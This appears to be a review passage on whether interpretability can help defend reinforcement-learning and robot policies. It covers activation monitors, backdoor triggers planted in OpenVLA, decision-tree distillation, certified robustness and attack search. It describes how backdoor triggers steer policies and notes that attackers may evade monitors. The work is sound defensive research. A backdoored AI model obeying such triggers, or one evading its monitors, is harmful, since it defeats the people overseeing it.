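KataGo's developers learned about the ring weakness from an attack, not from examining the network. People who hope that interpretability will make policies safer think that defenders could get there first. Their argument has three premises:

1. A flaw in a policy leaves a trace inside the network that people can read.
2. Defenders can find this trace before an attacker reveals the flaw.
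3. Finding it lets them repair the policy, or at least detect attacks on it.

The shortcut in Pong, where agents follow the opponent's paddle, comes closest to meeting all three, but Delfosse and colleagues found it by reading a decision tree rather than an ordinary network. For ordinary networks, most of the evidence comes from programs that monitor activations while a policy runs.

### Alarms on activations

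An activation monitor checks whether a policy's hidden-layer activations differ from those in normal runs. Developers first run the policy in conditions they trust and record its activations. They then choose a measure of how unusual new activations are, such as the log-likelihood that Gleave and colleagues computed for their robots, and a threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor can work even if nobody knows what the activations represent.

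Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, built a very simple monitor to detect backdoors. They used PPO to train an agent to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Each level had a wall of lava with a gap, plus three more lava squares. During training, they rewarded the agent for walking into the lava whenever the extra squares formed a cross with the wall. On levels without a cross, this agent did about as well as an agent without the backdoor.

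The trigger is hard to filter out of the observation because it consists of ordinary lava squares. Vyas and colleagues showed the same problem in Breakout with a trigger that looks like a missing brick. An earlier defence, which projects each frame onto the main directions of variation in clean frames, removed a white square in the corner of the screen but left the missing brick in place.

The monitor for the lava agent uses the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each neuron's activations, recorded across 10,000 clean episodes. It raises an alarm if too many activations in an episode fall outside these ranges. It flagged 92 per cent of episodes with the trigger and 3 per cent of those without.

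These figures are probably optimistic because they describe the best of nine ranges, each tested with 80 alarm thresholds, and a real defender would have no triggered episodes to help choose. The monitor may also be detecting an unusual arrangement of lava rather than the backdoor. Running it on the clean agent would help settle this, because a cross should cause few alarms there if the monitor detects the backdoor.

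Even a monitor this accurate would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If a share r of episodes contain an attack, and the monitor flags a share d of those and a share f of the others, then the probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(attack | alarm) = rd / ( rd + (1 − r)f )

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 episodes contain the trigger. The monitor flags 92 of them, but it also flags 2,997 of the 99,900 normal episodes, so only 3 per cent of its alarms are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm in a self-driving car could hand control to a person, but a person who gets 33 false alarms for each real one will soon start to ignore the alarms.

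### Predicting robot failures

Several studies from 2026 monitor vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These policies mostly learn by imitating demonstrations, so the studies give only indirect evidence about policies trained by reward. Most of the failures in these studies are also ordinary errors, such as a gripper closing too early, and involve no attacker.

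Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether a warning can come early enough to be useful. They ran the policy OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the start of the network, then used logistic regression to predict failure from each feature's average over the last 40 steps.

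To find out when a failure became unavoidable, they restored saved states of the simulator and ran the policy again from each one. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment from which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10 per cent. The table shows how the results on 95 new runs depended on the predicted probability of failure that triggers an alarm.

| Alarm threshold | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Successful runs with a false alarm | Median warning time |
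|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

Before the point of no return, the predictor using sparse features had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the one using raw activations. The confidence intervals overlap a lot, so the sparse features may not have helped.

In the early and middle parts of a run, the predictor did better than always guessing the more common outcome at that step, but this baseline is weak because success rates differ so much between tasks. OpenVLA put a book in a desk caddy 80 per cent of the time, but two moka pots on a stove only 12 per cent of the time. A program that only recognised the pots could beat the baseline without detecting anything wrong with a particular attempt. Comparing predictions within each task would rule out this explanation.

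Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, restricted their monitor to named features. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper will close next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active, and they checked the names on new episodes. For each named feature, the monitor tracks whether it is active, how often it has been active over three periods, and how often it switches on and off. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a score.

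The score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the monitor can report that the policy is closing the gripper too early.

On π0.5, a newer robot policy, this monitor, which used the named features, had an AUC of 0.991, and one that used all the activations had 0.988. The first caught 99 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs, while the second caught 95 per cent, with false alarms in 6 per cent. Their alarms came a median of 10 and 25 steps, respectively, after the failure had begun, so both monitors mostly detected failures instead of predicting them. On a physical robot, neither was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

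The names were less reliable as explanations. A language model used the monitor's record to write a short diagnosis, but identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues also fixed some features at a high value during a run. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π0.5, however, fixing a feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of an attack would have got the direction wrong.

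Policies trained partly by reinforcement learning can have similar features. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a small transformer that learned a sorting game from examples and then from reward. Some of its features responded to particular shapes and buckets, and one was active when the agent was trying out a possible rule. But there were only two rules to tell apart, and the paper did not test whether the features predict failures.

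### Backdoors in robot policies

An attacked policy may not appear to be failing. *TMT* (2026) tests monitors on three backdoors in a version of OpenVLA. In the first, a white patch disrupts whatever the robot is doing. In the second, a physical box makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal. In the third, the gripper opens when the instruction contains "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image. The paper fits each monitor to normal runs of three tasks, then tests it on other tasks.

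The table shows the share of triggered runs each monitor flagged, with the share of normal runs it flagged in brackets. ReDiffuser and FIPER are adapted from methods for detecting unreliable plans and ordinary failures, and TrustVLA is another backdoor detector.

| Monitor | Disrupted task | Attacker's goal | Opened gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDiffuser | 100% (4%) | 15% (0.3%) | 23% (0%) |
| FIPER | 0% (2%) | 5% (1%) | 26% (0%) |
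| TrustVLA | 100% (0.6%) | 18% (51%) | 0.4% (0.4%) |
| TMT | 100% (0.6%) | 83% (9%) | 74% (0%) |

ReDiffuser detected every disrupted run but missed most of the runs in which the robot competently pursued the attacker's goal. When it had normal runs of every task to learn from, it detected 69 per cent of the runs that pursued the attacker's goal. So part of the difficulty is distinguishing an attack from an unfamiliar task.

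TMT has two parts. One learns what the network's inputs normally look like after it has converted them into lists of numbers. The other learns how each layer normally changes these lists. If H(l) contains the activations entering layer l, this part predicts

Δ(l) = ( H(l + 1) − H(l) ) / σ(l)

from H(l), where σ(l) adjusts for the typical size of the change at that layer. A large prediction error means that the layer is processing the input in an unusual way.

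TMT monitors this error at only one layer, which it chooses by examining a run it has already identified as an attack on a familiar task. With this monitoring, TMT detected 74 per cent of the gripper attacks on new tasks; without it, TMT detected 15 per cent. The higher rate therefore depends on the trigger having appeared at least once. TMT is still useful, because its other part caught every gripper attack on familiar tasks without an earlier example, but these results do not show that defenders can find the flaw before an attacker uses it.

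Internal evidence was not always necessary. On a physical robot arm, TMT detected every run in which the box triggered the attacker's goal and raised no false alarms. A much simpler monitor that received only the robot's state, with no activations, did equally well. The test included at most 60 normal runs, so the absence of false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5 per cent.

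The same paper describes repairing the policies by retraining them. A frozen copy of the policy chooses actions in a scene without the trigger, and the developers carry out those actions in that scene and in an otherwise identical one with the trigger. They then train another copy to choose the same actions in both scenes. With the trigger present, success at the original task rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96 per cent, while success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

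This repair doesn't use the activations, and it requires developers to know the trigger. It works because the policy already acts correctly when the trigger is absent. A policy with an accidental weakness may have no correct action to copy.

### Searching before the trigger appears

To prevent the first attack, defenders would have to find a backdoor while it is inactive. The t-SNE plots in *UNIDOOR* suggest that this may be hard, because they showed no difference between clean and backdoored policies without the trigger. However, *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that backdoors tend to shift a policy's action probabilities even on ordinary inputs, especially in the tails of the distribution. The two results may be compatible, since a t-SNE plot can hide a small shift. But BehaviorGuard relies on the policy's outputs, so it does not show that a backdoor can be detected in the hidden layers.

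Vyas and colleagues describe an earlier detection method based on how sensitive a policy's advantage estimates are to each part of the observation. It did well in TrojAI, a US government competition to identify backdoored networks. But the competition supplied 300 policies for training and testing detectors, and someone who has bought a single driving policy can't afford to train hundreds of comparable ones.

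To find an accidental weakness, a defender would need to work out from the network which unusual input will make it fail. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) take a step towards this in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they describe each neuron with a logical combination of simple conditions, then use the description to choose a change to the input. In a spacecraft-landing game, they found a neuron whose description depended on the craft's horizontal position. A small change in that position took the neuron's activation from 4.00 to −4.48, and the policy switched from the left engine to the main one.

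This is a prediction from internal evidence, but a changed action isn't necessarily a mistake. In the blackjack example, changing the player's total from 20 to 14 turned off a neuron that responded to totals of 17 to 21, and the policy asked for another card, which is usually sensible at 14. The networks had only 64 neurons per layer and took a few meaningful numbers as input instead of an image. To describe the neurons of a large vision network this way, someone would first have to write down the relevant conditions.

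### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a network. The network first plays some games, and VIPER trains a tree to predict its actions. Then the tree plays, and VIPER labels each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken and trains a new tree on all the data so far. This teaches the tree what to do after its own mistakes.

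VIPER also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters. It samples each state in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a

where V(s) is the value of following the network from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first. In Pong, this difference might be 0.01 when the ball is far away and 1 when it is about to pass the paddle, so VIPER would sample the second state 100 times as often. For a perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for copying without these weights.

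Developers can prove things about a tree that are very hard to prove about a network. One example is certified robustness, which is a guarantee that no change to the input up to a certain size will alter the policy's action. An attack that fails gives no such guarantee, because a stronger one might succeed. For a tree in which each node compares one input with a threshold, the largest safe change is

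ε(s) = min max d(s, c)

The minimum is over the leaves that give a different action, and the maximum is over the conditions c on the path to each leaf. The distance d(s, c) is how much an input would have to change to satisfy c. Suppose the ball's height is 43 and the paddle's speed is 2, and the only leaf with a different action requires a height of at most 40 and a speed above 3. The height must fall by at least 3 and the speed must rise by more than 1, so the action stays the same as long as every input changes by less than 3.

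Bastani and colleagues computed this for five states in Pong in under three seconds each. On a network with the same seven inputs, Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. These timings are from 2018, so current tools may be faster, but an Atari network with 28,224 inputs is a much larger problem.

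A proof about the tree does not apply to the network it copied. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verification tool found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which it could miss the ball. The original network did not have this flaw, though it may have had others that nobody could check for. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one node, then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

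The copy can also leave out the flaw a defender is looking for. VIPER learns only what the network does in the states it encounters, so if a backdoor's trigger never appears in those states, the tree will not contain the backdoor. The tree is therefore a poor tool for finding a backdoor in the network, but replacing the network with the tree might remove the backdoor.

Developers who deploy the tree itself can rely on the proof, but the tree usually performs somewhat worse than the network. It matched the network in Pong, but in a simulated robot running task it scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189, a loss of 4 per cent. The Pong tree received the positions and velocities of the objects rather than the image, so the proof does not cover an attacker who alters the image to make the program that locates the ball misplace it.

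A tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to understand. The robot's tree had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through the calculations of trees this deep, even though each decision follows explicit rules.

Later researchers have tried copying policies into simpler models. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, copied policies for a car-racing game and three Atari games into linear models, which they report performed well and used the same features as the originals. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compared several kinds of copy on Atari and other games, and decision trees generally did best. But their copies take as input 16 numbers computed by a convolutional network, so the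 part of the policy that processes the image, where small perturbations cause harm, is no easier to check.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, derive a limit on how much a copy can lose. If J is the expected return, E the original policy and I the copy, then

J(I) ≥ J(E) + A − γD² / ( 2(1 − γ)³ )

A is the average advantage of the copy's actions over the original's, and is normally negative. D is the largest total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the last term exceeds the largest possible return unless D is below about 0.014. The bound is therefore more useful for designing a training method than for certifying a copy. It also applies to returns in the ordinary environment, so a copy that meets it could still lose badly to an adversary.

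### Policies that work through concepts

Developers can also force a policy to decide using a limited set of concepts. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) sorted a trained network's activations into 64 clusters and trained a new policy that receives only which cluster the current activations belong to. On a seven-by-seven Go board, the new policy won 99.1 per cent of its games against a standard program, compared with 98.5 per cent for the original PPO policy. Replacing the moves chosen in one cluster with random ones reduced the win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent, so the policy relied on that cluster.

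However, the opponent was a poor test of what the policy had lost. In another of Pravetz's experiments, a policy that ignored the board won 97.2 per cent of its games against the same program. In Breakout, the same method produced policies no better than random play. The clusters are also only numbered, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the loss of performance by choosing concepts by how much they matter for decisions, and derives a performance bound for the chosen set. This could help developers avoid omitting something the policy needs, but even a good set of concepts does not guarantee that the policy uses only those.

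Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that training a unit to predict a concept does not stop it from carrying other information. For example, a unit meant to report the distance to an obstacle could also vary slightly with the obstacle's colour. Later layers could then respond to a coloured sticker, even though stickers are not among the listed concepts. They propose penalising any information in a unit beyond its concept, which would make it harder to hide a trigger this way.

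### Defending without interpretation

Developers can also search directly for inputs or opponents that make a policy fail. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) does this for backdoors that an opponent triggers with a sequence of moves. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates promising sequences, to find moves that lead the policy to a low return. Once it has found a trigger, it plans the policy's own moves to avoid the damage. The search does not need to distinguish planted triggers from accidental weaknesses, since both lower the return.

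This kind of search has a much better record than interpretation at finding unknown weaknesses. It revealed that some robots fall over when their opponent lies down and that KataGo misjudges rings. But a search that finds nothing does not prove that a policy is safe. KataGo's developers trained it on the attacks researchers had found, and new attacks still succeeded.

A certificate rules out every attack within a defined set, including ones that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't cover attacks outside that set. For example, a guarantee that tiny changes to the observation won't alter a robot's action doesn't protect against an opponent who lies on the ground, because this changes the observation by far more than the certificate allows. Certifying a policy against every legal opponent would require a proof about whole games. Bastani and colleagues produced such a proof for their simplified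 Pong, where the opponent is a wall and the physics is known exactly.

Monitors cover a wider range of attacks but give no guarantee. An attacker who knows about a monitor may be able to evade it, and *BehaviorGuard* leaves such attackers to future work.

Interpretation might be most useful for deciding where to search for attacks, since the search can take a lot of computation, as it did with KataGo. If internal evidence could suggest which positions a network is likely to misjudge, an adversary could start from those instead of from ordinary games. To test this, researchers could give two teams the same policy and the same amount of computation, let only one examine the activations, and compare how many new weaknesses each finds.
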